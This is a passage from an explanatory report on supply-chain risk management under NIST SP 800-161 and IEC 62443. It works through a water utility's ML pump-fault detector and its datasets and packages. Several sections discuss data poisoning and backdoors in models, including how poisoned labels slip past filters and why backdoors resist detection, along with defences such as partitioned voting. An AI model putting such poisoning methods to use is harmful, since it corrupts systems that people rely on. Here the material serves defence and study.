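On these figures, changing supplier reduces the risk most for the money. The committee instead chooses a cheaper mix of measures from the first two rows, including hard-to-copy labels, and concludes that the risk falls from high to moderate. Boyens and colleagues do not explain how reductions of 10% and 20% bring the risk down to moderate.

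### From a threat scenario to a remaining risk

That scenario is one of six in an appendix on the "Risk Exposure Framework", a template for analysing one threat at a time. The organisation describes who or what might cause harm, which vulnerability they would exploit and which parts of the organisation would suffer. It then estimates

exposure = impact × likelihood

and compares the result with the risk it has said it will accept. If the exposure is too high, it lists possible controls with their costs, estimates how each would change the impact or likelihood, and calculates what risk would remain.

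The scenario closest to the problem of third-party packages involves a company that sells financial software. Its product contains Apache Struts, a real and widely used open-source component, and the company has failed to install a security fix for it. Criminals could use the flaw to steal customers' unpublished financial results. The company puts the impact at $350 million and the likelihood at 20% a year, so its exposure is

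$350 million × 0.20 = $70 million a year

Its limit is $20 million. It considers training developers, keeping a component inventory and monitoring components for new vulnerabilities, at a combined cost of $2.5 million to $3.5 million. These measures would not change the impact, but the company expects them to cut the likelihood to 5%:

$350 million × 0.05 = $17.5 million a year

The remaining risk appears to fall just within the limit. If the measures cut the likelihood to 6% instead, the exposure would be $21 million and the company would need to do more. Few organisations could estimate the likelihood of an attack to within one percentage point.

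The comparison is also mistaken because the company's limit is the most it is willing to lose in a single event, whereas $17.5 million is an average over many years. If the attack happens, the company still loses $350 million. To meet its limit as written, it would have to reduce the impact, perhaps by storing less customer data or buying insurance. The template is still useful because it makes people write down their assumptions, but its precise-looking results are only as reliable as the estimates that go into it.

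### Whom it binds

Federal agencies have the strongest obligation to follow SP 800-161. An audit for CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, states that the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes NIST's standards and guidelines mandatory for them. Agencies still have discretion, because SP 800-161 tells them to select and adapt controls based on their own risks. The guidance does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve its use.

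Enforcement comes mainly through audits. Each federal agency must have an independent evaluation of its security programme every year, according to the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) from CIGIE and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president.

For everyone else, the guidance is voluntary unless a contract requires it, so the detector's vendor must follow only the terms the utility negotiates.

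In January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) cancelled a separate federal rule that required agencies to obtain attestations from software producers, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". In these attestations, companies declared that they followed secure development practices, whereas PyPI's attestations concern a particular release. Agencies may still use the attestation form and write contracts that require an SBOM on request. They must continue to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.

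The law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) stresses that agency heads remain responsible for security and that the earlier material is now optional. OMB's memorandum did not cancel SP 800-161, but software producers can no longer assume that every agency will ask for the same declaration.

### Legal bans on suppliers

Under cybersecurity supply chain risk management (C-SCRM), an organisation may assess a supplier as risky and still accept it, but it has no such choice when the law bans a product. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, for example, prohibits certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council to coordinate supply-chain security across the government and allows officials to order agencies to exclude or remove a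 named supplier's products.

NIST SP 800-161 tells agencies to check for legal bans on suppliers, either as part of their risk assessment or separately. Buying from a banned supplier breaks the law unless an exception or waiver applies, however good the supplier's security is. For products bought before a ban took effect, the agency has to find out whether it may keep them and, if so, whether it can reduce the threat.

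The lack of a ban is equally poor evidence that a supplier is safe. A respected university could release a poisoned dataset without appearing on any list of prohibited companies.

### The 2026 guides on plans and supplier research

NIST published two companion documents in the summer of 2026. The first, SP 800-18 Revision 2, *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026), is about writing plans for individual systems and replaces guidance from February 2006. NIST's announcement of the revision, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, describes three connected plans for each system, covering security, privacy and supply-chain risk.

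The guide links the contents of these plans to the steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework, the process agencies use to approve and monitor systems. It also provides example outlines and encourages machine-readable formats, so that software can collect the information and show it on a dashboard. These formats could help keep the C-SCRM plan a "living document", as Boyens and colleagues want, because a plan in an ordinary text file can easily go out of date after the system's next update.

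The second document, SP 1326, is a quick-start guide to due diligence, the research a buyer does on a supplier. NIST released it on 8 July after a draft in 2024. According to NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, the guide is meant to set out the minimum reasonable research, based on SP 800-161.

SP 800-161 has a much longer list of factors for federal agencies. Six concern the purchase, including how critical the product is and how easily the agency could replace it. Another 12 concern the product and supplier, including finances, foreign ownership, past security incidents and the supplier's own supply chain. Boyens and colleagues caution that a warning sign under one factor does not prove the risk is unacceptable. Since December 2025, NIST has offered a fillable version of Boyens and colleagues' questionnaire for deciding what an assessment should cover.

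### How well agencies have implemented it

The most systematic evidence predates the current revision. In *Information Technology* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies against seven basic practices from NIST's guidance. These included having an agency-wide strategy, reviewing potential suppliers and checking for compromised products before use.

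None of the agencies had fully implemented all seven practices, and 14 had implemented none. Six agencies had adopted the most common practice, and no other practice had more than three. GAO made 145 recommendations. If each one stands for a practice that an agency had not fully implemented, the agencies had completed

(23 × 7) − 145 = 16

of 161 possible practices, or about 10%.

The agencies most often blamed a lack of federal guidance, and several said they were waiting for the new purchasing council to issue some. GAO was not persuaded, because NIST had published the first edition of SP 800-161 in 2015 and OMB had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016. In May 2021, six agencies sent GAO updates, but none had fully implemented its recommendations, according to the trade publication Industrial Cyber.

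More recent evidence covers individual agencies and is less complete. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that an audit for fiscal 2025 rated the Small Business Administration's supply-chain risk management "defined", the second of five levels. The agency reached the top level for responding to incidents. These ratings measure how mature an agency's processes are. Neither the ratings nor GAO's study shows whether agencies with higher ratings suffer fewer supply-chain attacks.

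The Environmental Protection Agency still had weaknesses in July 2026. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) warned that attackers or insiders could steal, delete or alter the agency's data without effective controls for supply-chain risk, data loss and access rights. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed its C-SCRM strategy only in fiscal 2025, about nine years after OMB's requirement took effect. According to FedScoop, the department cited the strategy as progress when it rejected an audit's recommendations, and argued that many of the recommended actions were already under way or complete.

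## Applying SP 800-161 to datasets and open-source libraries

The pump vendor can apply most of SP 800-161 to its software packages with little change. The guidance is harder to apply to the vibration dataset, because much of it assumes a supplier who will answer questions. Even a complete set of records would not show whether the recordings are labeled correctly.

### What the text covers

None of the chapters, control families or threat scenarios listed in the contents of SP 800-161 is about machine learning, so applying it to a trained model means interpreting general wording. SP 800-161 defines supply-chain risk as potential harm from "suppliers, their supply chains, their products, or their services". This is broad enough to cover datasets and packages, which are products even if nobody sells them.

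In SP 800-161, Boyens and colleagues describe a typical commercial program as containing smaller commercial or open-source components from several tiers of suppliers. They warn that updates to the main program often leave flawed components in place, and that users may be unable to detect them. The detector and its 60 packages fit this description well.

SP 800-161 is less clear about data. It lists information that passes through the supply chain among the things to protect, giving the example of intellectual property contained in a product. A public dataset has no secrets to steal, so its integrity matters more than its confidentiality. SP 800-161 defines integrity as guarding products against improper modification and ensuring their authenticity and "pedigree". This definition covers an attacker who relabels recordings of worn bearings, but it does not obviously cover curators who mislabelled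 them originally, although SP 800-161 also lists quality as a concern.

The 2022 paper from ODNI's counterintelligence center adapts supply-chain assessment to machine learning. The assessor considers what an attacker might want, from stealing training data to disrupting infrastructure, and has the means to do. For a pre-trained model, the assessor needs to know how and on what data its developers trained it, and who had access to it. For an outside service, the assessor judges how likely the provider is to exploit its access at each stage.

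ODNI also describes a risk that involves no tampering. Inputs crafted to fool one model often fool another, even one with a different design. An attacker who knows which public model the vendor started from could develop misleading vibration signals on a copy, then try them on the detector. Provenance records could help an attacker identify that model, which is a reason for the utility to obtain the records but not publish them.

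### Controls and evidence

The controls below come from SP 800-161. The evidence in the other two columns is an interpretation for the pump detector, not NIST's wording.

| Control | Evidence for the vibration dataset | Evidence for a package |
|---|---|---|
| CM-8, component inventory | Its name and version, and which models the vendor trained on it | An entry in the lock file, even for a transitive dependency |
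| SR-4, provenance | Who recorded which pumps, when, and every later processing step | The source repository and a signed build record |
| SR-6, supplier assessment | Who can change the dataset, and how they handle reported errors | How many people maintain it, who can publish, and how fast they fix flaws |
| SI-7, integrity | File hashes, checked on download and before each retraining | The hash of the exact release, checked at installation |
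| SR-11, authenticity | Proof that the files came from the named curators | Proof that the release came from the real project and not a lookalike |
| SR-10, inspection | An expert's own labels for a sample of recordings | A malware scan and a trial installation on an isolated machine |

The utility's engineer would have to ask the vendor for most of this. The vendor can find much of the evidence about the packages on PyPI and in public code repositories, but the dataset's curators may never have recorded who labelled which examples.

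### Assessing the dataset

All figures in this assessment and the next are invented to illustrate the method.

The utility's directors have already framed the risk: they can tolerate a day without the detector but not a month of missed pump failures.

To assess the dataset, the engineer considers the possibility that it labels worn bearings as healthy for one make of pump. The utility owns a dozen pumps of that make. Suppose three fail within a year before anyone suspects the detector. Each emergency repair costs $200,000 more than a planned one, so the impact is $600,000.

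Such labels could be accidental or deliberate. The engineer puts the chance of a serious accidental error at 4% a year, based on mistakes found in similar datasets. For deliberate poisoning there is no useful historical rate, so the engineer guesses 0.5%. The exposure is

$600,000 × (0.04 + 0.005) = $27,000 a year

In response, the vendor could test the detector on several hundred of the utility's own recordings, with labels checked against repair records, for $8,000 a year. Suppose this catches 80% of accidental errors but only 20% of deliberate ones, because an attacker would try to hide them. The remaining exposure is

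$600,000 × (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 0.8) = $7,200 a year

The test saves $19,800 a year, more than twice its cost. If the guess about attackers is ten times too low, the saving rises to $25,200, so the utility can decide on the test without knowing the true rate. The remaining exposure depends much more on the guess and would rise to $28,800 in the same case.

The test does not meet the directors' limit, because a poisoned dataset that passes it could still cause months of missed failures. The utility could meet the limit by having a technician take readings with a handheld vibration meter every two weeks. This would reduce the damage from an error, whatever its cause. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning similarly recommends treating a generative AI model as an untrusted component and designing the system so that bad outputs do less harm.

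For monitoring, the vendor checks the dataset's hash before each retraining, and the utility compares the detector's warnings with what its repair crews find. A change of dataset or curator would trigger a new assessment.

### Assessing a package

The second component, one of the vendor's transitive dependencies, is a small package that reads sensor files. A malicious release of the package could steal a password stored on the vendor's build machine for remote maintenance of the utility's server. The engineer estimates that isolating the server, rebuilding it and running the pumps by hand for a week would cost $400,000.

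Assume a 0.1% chance each year that someone publishes a malicious release of this package. The release stays online for three hours, roughly the longest estimate for LiteLLM's March versions. If the vendor's build pipeline installs the newest versions once a day, it has a 3-in-24 chance of picking up the bad one:

0.001 × 3/24 × $400,000 = $50 a year

Nobody would carry out a supplier assessment to reduce a $50 risk. SP 800-161's list for federal agencies has 18 factors, so assessing every package that way would require 60 × 18 = 1,080 answers. But 60 packages with the same risk add up to about $3,000 a year, and one lock file covers them all. If the vendor updates the lock file once a month, the total falls to about

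60 × 0.001 × 3/730 × $400,000 ≈ $100 a year

where 730 is the number of hours in a month. The vendor should therefore assess packages as a group and save individual attention for the few that would do unusual damage.

This calculation depends on somebody else finding the malicious release within three hours. If the release stays online for a month, the vendor's monthly update will probably include it. Removing the maintenance password from the build machine would help in either case. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of restriction, known as least privilege, for AI software, along with malware scanning, integrity checks, and testing the code by both analysing and running it.

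To monitor the package, the vendor compares its lock file with new security advisories. The utility also needs a contract term that requires the vendor to report a compromise, which is the purpose of another control, SR-8.

### Suppliers with no contract

Boyens and colleagues note that agreements usually settle who is responsible for what. They suggest talking to suppliers directly and accepting existing evidence, such as certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The volunteer who maintains the sensor-file package probably has no certificate and may not reply to emails. Nobody could question the owners of every website in a scraped dataset.

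NIST's newer work on AI mostly keeps the same method. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general list of security goals to AI. It recommends that organisations give the provenance of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. For security requirements in contracts, however, it states that "the method remains the same as any other type of software". This is reasonable for the utility's contract with its vendor, but it doesn't help the vendor with curators who have no contract with it.

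In their draft, Megas and colleagues cite SP 800-161 for all ten supply-chain goals, but only in the column on resisting attacks that use AI. In the column on securing AI systems, they refer readers to other guides. The draft therefore does little to explain how SP 800-161 applies to training data or models.

The vendor has four ways to make up for a missing contract.

The vendor can control what enters its own systems, even though it cannot control the curators. It could put every dataset and package into one internal store, where staff record its hash, scan it and approve it, and let the training machines read only from that store. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) recommends verifying the integrity, provenance and security of acquired AI components, including datasets, before using them, and gives this task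 high priority. The vendor can run such a store without anyone else's cooperation, but its checks will find only the problems that available tools can detect.

**Choosing maintained sources.** The Australian Signals Directorate calls trusted sources a simple and effective way to reduce the risk of poisoned data and models. For models, it adds that trusted sources do not remove all risk and that users should treat everything from the web as untrusted. LiteLLM had active maintainers and millions of weekly installs, but attackers still published malicious versions twice. Active maintenance is better evidence that problems will be fixed quickly than that they will not occur.

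The vendor can pay the maintainer of a critical package for support. This creates the contract that SP 800-161 assumes, which the vendor can use to ask for signed releases and quick warnings about problems. The vendor can also fork the package, which means copying the code and maintaining a separate version. It then controls every release but has to make or copy every future fix. If each fork took a week of work a year, 60 of them would take more than one engineer's full time, so forking makes sense only for a few packages. For the dataset, the vendor could pay the curators to check their labels, or it could record more pumps itself.

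The utility can use its contract with the vendor to ask for the evidence in the table. SP 800-218A recommends tracking the provenance of training data where it is known and documenting which data has no known provenance. Even a vendor with poor records can list the data whose provenance it doesn't know. But NIST only suggests that developers "consider" disclosing the provenance of their training data, so the utility would need to make disclosure a contract term. A vendor might refuse, citing trade secrecy, and a small utility may have little bargaining power.

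### Inventories that stop at the product

The utility could satisfy a basic inventory requirement by listing only the detector and its vendor. If researchers later announced that the vibration dataset was poisoned, the engineer could not tell from that inventory that the detector was trained on it.

Megas and colleagues note that suppliers increasingly build AI into existing products, and that buyers may not easily recognise it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to ask about any AI features that suppliers add to systems already in use.

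Megas and colleagues rank data inventories as priority 1 for securing AI systems and software inventories as priority 2. They also want records of changes made to data in memory during training. For example, the vendor's program might add random noise to each recording so that the detector learns to handle noisy sensors. The altered copies are not saved to disk, so the hash of the stored dataset does not cover them. A malicious package could also change the recordings in memory without leaving a trace in the stored dataset.

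NIST's (2026) outline of AI security controls, which includes predictive maintenance, would extend two controls. It adds machine learning libraries, data and pipeline settings, and model files to CM-2, the approved record of how a system is set up. For CM-4, the analysis an organisation makes before changing a system, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. For example, a new version of a signal-processing package might filter vibration slightly differently, pass every malware scan and still cause the detector to miss faults. The vendor would find this only by testing the detector again, which SP 800-218A recommends after retraining or adding a data source.

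A list of outside suppliers also leaves out the utility's own recordings. NIST's taxonomy describes an attack on systems that detect intrusions in industrial plants. Operators often retrain such systems on plant data because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the system to accept them, so a later attack goes undetected. The pump vendor should therefore record and check the utility's data the same way as the public dataset.

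### Poisoned data that passes every control

A dataset that labels worn bearings as healthy could satisfy every control in the table, because none of them measures poisoning. The closest control is inspecting a sample, which could easily miss a few dozen bad recordings among many thousands.

SP 800-218A goes further by adding a practice for training data, which NIST's general software guidance lacked. The first task in this practice is to analyse the data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use. The suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering and human review, but NIST does not specify how much poisoning they have to catch. The overlay outline suggests that organisations set minimum levels of trust for their training data and not deploy a model that fails to meet them, but it lets organisations choose the levels. A vendor could follow both documents and still use a filter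 that misses nearly all disguised poison, as the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested did.

Theoretical results give reason to doubt that a better control could fully solve this. NIST's taxonomy cites work showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If a short pattern in the vibration signal always appears with the label "healthy", the training program cannot distinguish it from a genuine sign of a healthy pump. The taxonomy also cites an impossibility result for defenses against attacks on one subgroup of the data, such as a single make of pump.

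An older method from the taxonomy shows how a reasonable check can fail. The vendor trains the detector with and without a given recording and discards the recording if accuracy falls. With *A* for accuracy on trusted test data and *D* for the rest of the training set, it keeps recording *i* only if

*A*(*D* plus *i*) ≥ *A*(*D*)

This can remove recordings that make the detector worse overall. A recording that helps create a backdoor may pass, because the detector still performs normally on test data without the trigger.

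The Australian Signals Directorate says preventing data risks is often more effective than detecting them. It recommends documenting collection methods, reviewing data for obvious errors, and cleaning it to remove noise and outliers. It also suggests training several models on different datasets or subsets and investigating when their results differ.

NIST's taxonomy includes a stricter version of this last idea, which limits the effect of poisoned examples without having to find them. The vendor divides the recordings into separate subsets, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A planted recording enters only one subset, so it can change at most one vote. If *a* models vote "failing" and *b* vote "healthy", an attacker has to change *k* votes such that

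*a* − *k* < *b* + *k*, or *k* > (*a* − *b*)/2

With 51 models and a vote of 45 to 6, *k* must be at least 20, so no set of 19 planted recordings could reverse the result.

This protection leaves each model with little training data. If the dataset had 500 recordings of failing pumps, each model would learn from about ten of them and would probably be a poor detector. The guarantee also disappears if all 51 models start from the same downloaded model and it has a backdoor, so the vendor would have to train each one from scratch.

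Therefore, ODNI's view that existing frameworks are adequate if organisations apply them differently holds up fairly well for packages. For datasets, SP 800-161 can improve the records and limit who has access, but the utility still needs a way to cope when a detector is wrong.

### NIST's newer documents in late 2026

| Document | Status | Main addition | Limit for the pump detector |
|---|---|---|---|
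| Taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2) | Published March 2025 | Describes attacks, known defences and their weaknesses | Not a set of controls |
| SP 800-218A | Published July 2024 | Checks on training data and acquired models | Written for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models, and covers only development |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft from December 2025 | Gives data provenance the same weight as software origin | Contents may change |
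| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Outline from January 2026 | Adapts ordinary controls to predictive maintenance | Incomplete |

The overlays are the closest match for the detector but the least finished. The outline contains draft text for 11 controls. Provenance, component authenticity and the basic integrity control, SI-7, appear only in a list of possible additions. NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In October, however, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still contained only the January outline for predictive AI. NIST will not require organisations to use the finished overlays.

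The project's new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old titles. NIST is also renaming the Cyber AI Profile. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the comment period has closed, NIST held three working sessions in April and May, and it is reviewing the comments.

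SP 800-218A is final, but NIST is revising the general software guidance it supplements. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management C-SCRM* lists a December 2025 draft of the new version.

The utility can act without waiting for the drafts. NIST intends organisations to adapt SP 800-218A to their own needs, and a buyer can use parts of it for a small pump-fault detector. The contract could require the vendor to check acquired datasets and models before use (task PW.4.4), list training data of unknown origin (PW.3.2) and supply hashes or signatures for the finished model (PS.2.1). NIST also recommends that such an agreement state which party is responsible for each task and how that party will show it has done the work.

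## How IEC 62443 works

IEC 62443 covers the security of a working plant, whereas SP 800-161 covers mainly how an organisation chooses and supervises its suppliers. Only a small part of the IEC 62443 series is about third-party components.

The IEC 62443 standards are not free, so the account below of parts 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3 relies on published summaries, mainly ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*. The details of parts 4-1 and 4-2 come mostly from drafts of European amendments, which are public but not yet in force.

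### Why plants have their own standard

ISAGCA reports that ISA's committee considered using ordinary IT security standards for plants but soon found them insufficient for systems whose failure can kill people or damage the environment. IT security traditionally puts confidentiality first, then integrity and availability, whereas ISAGCA's order for plants is safety, integrity, availability and confidentiality. A stolen record of the water utility's pump speeds would do little harm, but false pressure readings could lead an operator to burst a main.

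Plants also change slowly. CCI, a Spanish industrial cybersecurity centre, gives product lifetimes of 15 to 30 years and notes that operators often cannot install security patches straight away. The utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install one, then check that the patched controller still runs the pumps correctly.

Some equipment is too old to support modern safeguards, so the standards accept compensating countermeasures, which are other safeguards that make up for what a device cannot do. If a 20-year-old pump controller can't check passwords, the utility could lock it in a cabinet and put a firewall in front of it.

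Old equipment posed less risk when control systems used specialised technology and had few outside connections. Over the past two decades, plants have adopted Windows and standard internet protocols, and their owners have connected them to other networks because their data is valuable. ISAGCA's list of notable attacks includes Havex, which reached control systems through the supply chain in 2013.

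Security measures can cause accidents. Part 3-3 therefore forbids measures that interfere with the essential functions of a high-availability system, unless a risk assessment supports them. Essential functions include the safety system, control of the equipment, and the operator's ability to see and operate it. For example, a login screen must not stop an operator from shutting down a pump in an emergency, and the pumps must keep working if the firewall cuts them off from every other network.

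### Roles and parts

The asset owner, here the water utility, is accountable for the control system and operates it. Product suppliers make the hardware and software. An integration service provider designs, installs and tests the system at the plant, and a maintenance service provider looks after it from then on. One company can have several roles. For instance, the pump detector's vendor is a product supplier, but would also be a service provider if it maintained the detector on site.

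| Part | Subject | Who mainly uses it | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | The owner's security programme | Asset owners | 2024 |
| 2-4 | Security of installation and maintenance work | Service providers | 2023 |
| 3-2 | Risk assessment and the division into zones | Asset owners and integrators | 2020 |
| 3-3 | Technical requirements for a whole control system | System suppliers, integrators and asset owners | 2013 |
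| 4-1 | Secure product development | Product suppliers | 2018 |
| 4-2 | Technical requirements for components | Product suppliers | 2019 |

The IEC 62443 standards are supposed to be updated every five years, but part 3-3, which contains the main technical requirements for systems, is now 13 years old. Singapore Standards eShop's *Draft SS IEC 62443-2-4:2026* (2026) adopts a 2023 IEC edition of part 2-4, although ISAGCA's list from June 2025 gives an older date for that part. exida's *The CRA Timeline* (2026) shows second editions of parts 4-1 and 4-2 in preparation, and European committees are separately amending those parts and part 3-3.

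In December 2025 the IEC added part 1-6, on connected industrial devices, to the series. IEC (2025) describes it as part of a continuing effort to revise the series for new technologies. Part 1-6 is a provisional type of document that the IEC withdraws automatically after four years.

Parts 2-1, 2-4 and 4-1 concern how organisations work, so they use a scale of maturity rather than technical strength. At level 1, a company improvises and may document nothing. At level 2, it has written procedures but may not have put them all into practice. Level 3 requires evidence that people follow the procedures throughout the organisation, and level 4 requires the company to measure and improve them. A buyer should ask for at least level 3 from a supplier whose product matters, because a level 2 supplier may have a good procedure for checking software libraries but never have followed it.

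### Zones and conduits

Part 3-2 has seven steps. At one of the utility's pumping stations, they might go like this:

1. The utility defines the system under consideration. It lists the equipment and every outside connection, including the one that the controllers' manufacturer uses for remote maintenance.
2. It makes a first estimate of the risk, drawing on its existing safety studies.
3. It divides the system into zones, which are groups of assets with common security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between zones.
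4. It compares the first estimate with the risk it is willing to tolerate.
5. If the risk is too high, it assesses each zone and conduit in detail and sets a target security level for each.
6. It writes the results into a cybersecurity requirements specification, which integrators and suppliers then work from.
7. As asset owner, it formally approves the specification.

For the third step, part 3-2 requires or recommends separating certain assets from the rest. Business computers should not share a zone with control equipment. Safety equipment, wireless devices, devices that connect through outside networks, and temporarily connected devices such as a technician's laptop should also be kept separate. The pumping station might have one zone for the controllers and operators' screens, another for the automatic pressure shutdown, and a third for wireless vibration sensors.

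Zones limit how far an attack can spread. An intruder who steals a password on the business network can reach the pump controllers only through the conduit, where a firewall might let through maintenance reports and nothing else. Zones help less against a compromised product, because the utility itself installs it inside the zone. The conduit can still stop malicious code from sending stolen data out or fetching further instructions, but it can't stop the code from misusing equipment in the same zone.

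Part 3-2 lets the asset owner choose how to calculate risk. It includes examples of a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity. Two utilities with identical stations could therefore set different target security levels, so a reader can learn little about a plant from its target level without seeing the risk assessment used to set it.

### Security levels

Part 3-3 defines four levels by the kind of attacker that the protection should withstand:

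| Level | Type of violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High |

Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024) adds a level 0, for cases where no protection is necessary.

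This scale suits supply-chain attacks poorly. An attacker with a stolen publishing password may have few resources and know nothing about industrial systems, which seems to match level 2, but a malicious update they publish can still reach equipment inside a level 4 zone.

A zone has a separate level for each of seven "foundational requirements", which organise all the technical requirements in the series. The standards also distinguish three uses of the scale. The target level is the one the zone needs, according to the owner's risk assessment. The capability level is the one a product can provide by itself when properly installed and configured. The achieved level is the one the owner measures once the system is running. The figures below, for the zone that contains the pump controllers, are invented.

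| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Target | Capability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication | Knowing which person, program or device is connecting | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Use control | Limiting what each of them may do | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Keeping information secret | 1 | 1 | 1 |
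| 5. Restricted data flow | Dividing networks and limiting traffic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Timely response to events | Recording and reporting security violations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Resource availability | Keeping essential functions running | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The IEC writes such a set of levels as a vector, so the target here is (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3). The zone meets its target only if

achieved level *i* ≥ target level *i*, for every *i* from 1 to 7

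This zone fails the first requirement because the staff all share one password, even though the controllers can give each operator a separate account. It meets the third requirement even though the controllers fall short of level 3. They lack only automatic alerts, and the utility has made up for this with a separate monitoring tool. A certificate for the controllers would show their capability level but not the shared password or the extra tool.

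### Rules on third-party components

The asset owner has the broadest duty. Under part 2-1, its own programme must include requirements for security throughout the supply chain. *ISA/IEC 62443 Addresses Supply Chain Challenges* (Santos and Stabelin, 2025) recommends assessing suppliers, auditing them regularly and putting security terms in their contracts. It does not tie this advice to particular clauses of the standard, so the advice is better read as good practice than as IEC 62443 requirements.

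Part 4-1 sets more specific duties for product suppliers. The examples in the last column are for the manufacturer of a pump controller and do not come from the standard.

| Requirement | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SM-6 | File integrity | The manufacturer lets customers check that an update is unaltered |
| SM-7, SM-8 | Security of the development environment and control of private keys | Its build tools cannot read the key that signs updates |
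| SM-9 | Security requirements for externally provided components | The controller contains an open-source networking library |
| SM-10 | Custom components from third-party suppliers | A contractor wrote the controller's display software |
| DM-1 to DM-5 | Receiving, reviewing, assessing, addressing and disclosing security problems | A researcher reports a flaw in the networking library |
| SUM-1, SUM-2 | Qualifying and documenting security updates | The manufacturer tests the repaired version and explains what it changes |
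| SUM-3 | Documentation on updates to an operating system or other software that the product depends on | Customers learn whether an operating-system patch works with the controller |
| SUM-4, SUM-5 | Delivering updates, and doing so in good time | Customers receive the repair before their next planned shutdown |

SM-7 and SM-8 are as relevant to suppliers as the two requirements that mention outside components. In LiteLLM's March compromise, a security scanner could read the project's publishing credentials, a weakness in the development environment.

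The draft amendment to 4-1, published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026), would remove the current SM-10 and reuse its number for a policy on handling vulnerabilities. It would also define a third-party component as one that an independent supplier develops and maintains, including one made to order. These changes would probably bring custom and ready-made components under the same requirement, SM-9. A note in the draft extends update management to keeping third-party libraries current before a product's release, and the draft also adds a definition of the software bill of materials.

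Part 4-1 applies to whoever develops and maintains the product, but not to integrators or users. If an integrator adds a library while installing the controller, the manufacturer's compliance with part 4-1 does not cover that library. The owner would have to address the library's risk through part 2-4, which covers the integrator's security processes.

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 deal with what the finished system and its components can do. The IEC derived the component requirements in 4-2 from the system requirements in 3-3, and the most relevant ones fall under system integrity. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), the draft amendment from the European committee for electrotechnical standards, sets them out by capability level:

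| Requirement | Level 1 | Added at level 2 | Added at level 3 | Added at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR 3.1, communication integrity | Protect the data that the component sends against alteration | Verify where received data came from | Nothing | Nothing |
| CR 3.2, malicious code | Detect malicious code and prevent its installation | Report which version of the protection is running | Nothing | Nothing |
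| CR 3.4, software and information integrity | Check stored software, settings and other information, and report the results | Check that they are authentic | Send an automatic alert about an attempted unauthorised change | Nothing |

For these three requirements, level 4 adds no functions to those a component needs at level 3, although it is meant to protect against an attacker with more resources and stronger motivation. Buyers should therefore check the individual requirements rather than assume that a higher level strengthens all of them.

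A component can meet CR 3.2 and CR 3.4 with help from outside the component. A small controller that cannot run anti-malware software may rely on a firewall that inspects incoming traffic. For CR 3.4, the draft recommends that the supplier list the software and information that need integrity checks and justify any omissions. Other requirements cover support for updates, the integrity of the startup process, component inventories, and "roots of trust", the built-in keys or certificates used to determine what else a device can trust.

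None of these checks would stop a malicious update that the supplier had signed, like LiteLLM's October release. The supplier would have to catch the problem earlier, by following the development requirements in part 4-1.

### Certification and its value

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, even though the IEC gave the series "horizontal" status in 2021 and ISA describes the standards as applicable to all industry sectors. Buyers usually make the standards binding through purchasing. The utility can put its target levels into the contract for a new control system and accept only products with matching capability levels.

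Independent certification saves each buyer from checking these claims. ISASecure, a scheme run by a non-profit institute, certifies development processes against part 4-1, components against 4-2 and control systems against 3-3. A component or system can pass only if its supplier developed it under a process that meets the scheme's 4-1 requirements, so the assessment covers how the supplier handles outside components. In mid-2025 the institute was also developing a certificate for whole plants. The IECEE, the IEC's own certification system, certifies service providers, products and product development. Cisco has had its development process and several of its products certified.

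Certification checks whether a product has the required functions and whether its supplier follows the required process, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed. ISAGCA lists a lower likelihood of a successful attack among the standards' benefits, which is plausible, but gives no figures to support this.

Good figures would be hard to collect. Suppose 2% of uncertified plants and 1% of certified ones suffer a serious attack each year, two invented rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a researcher would need to follow, in each group, about

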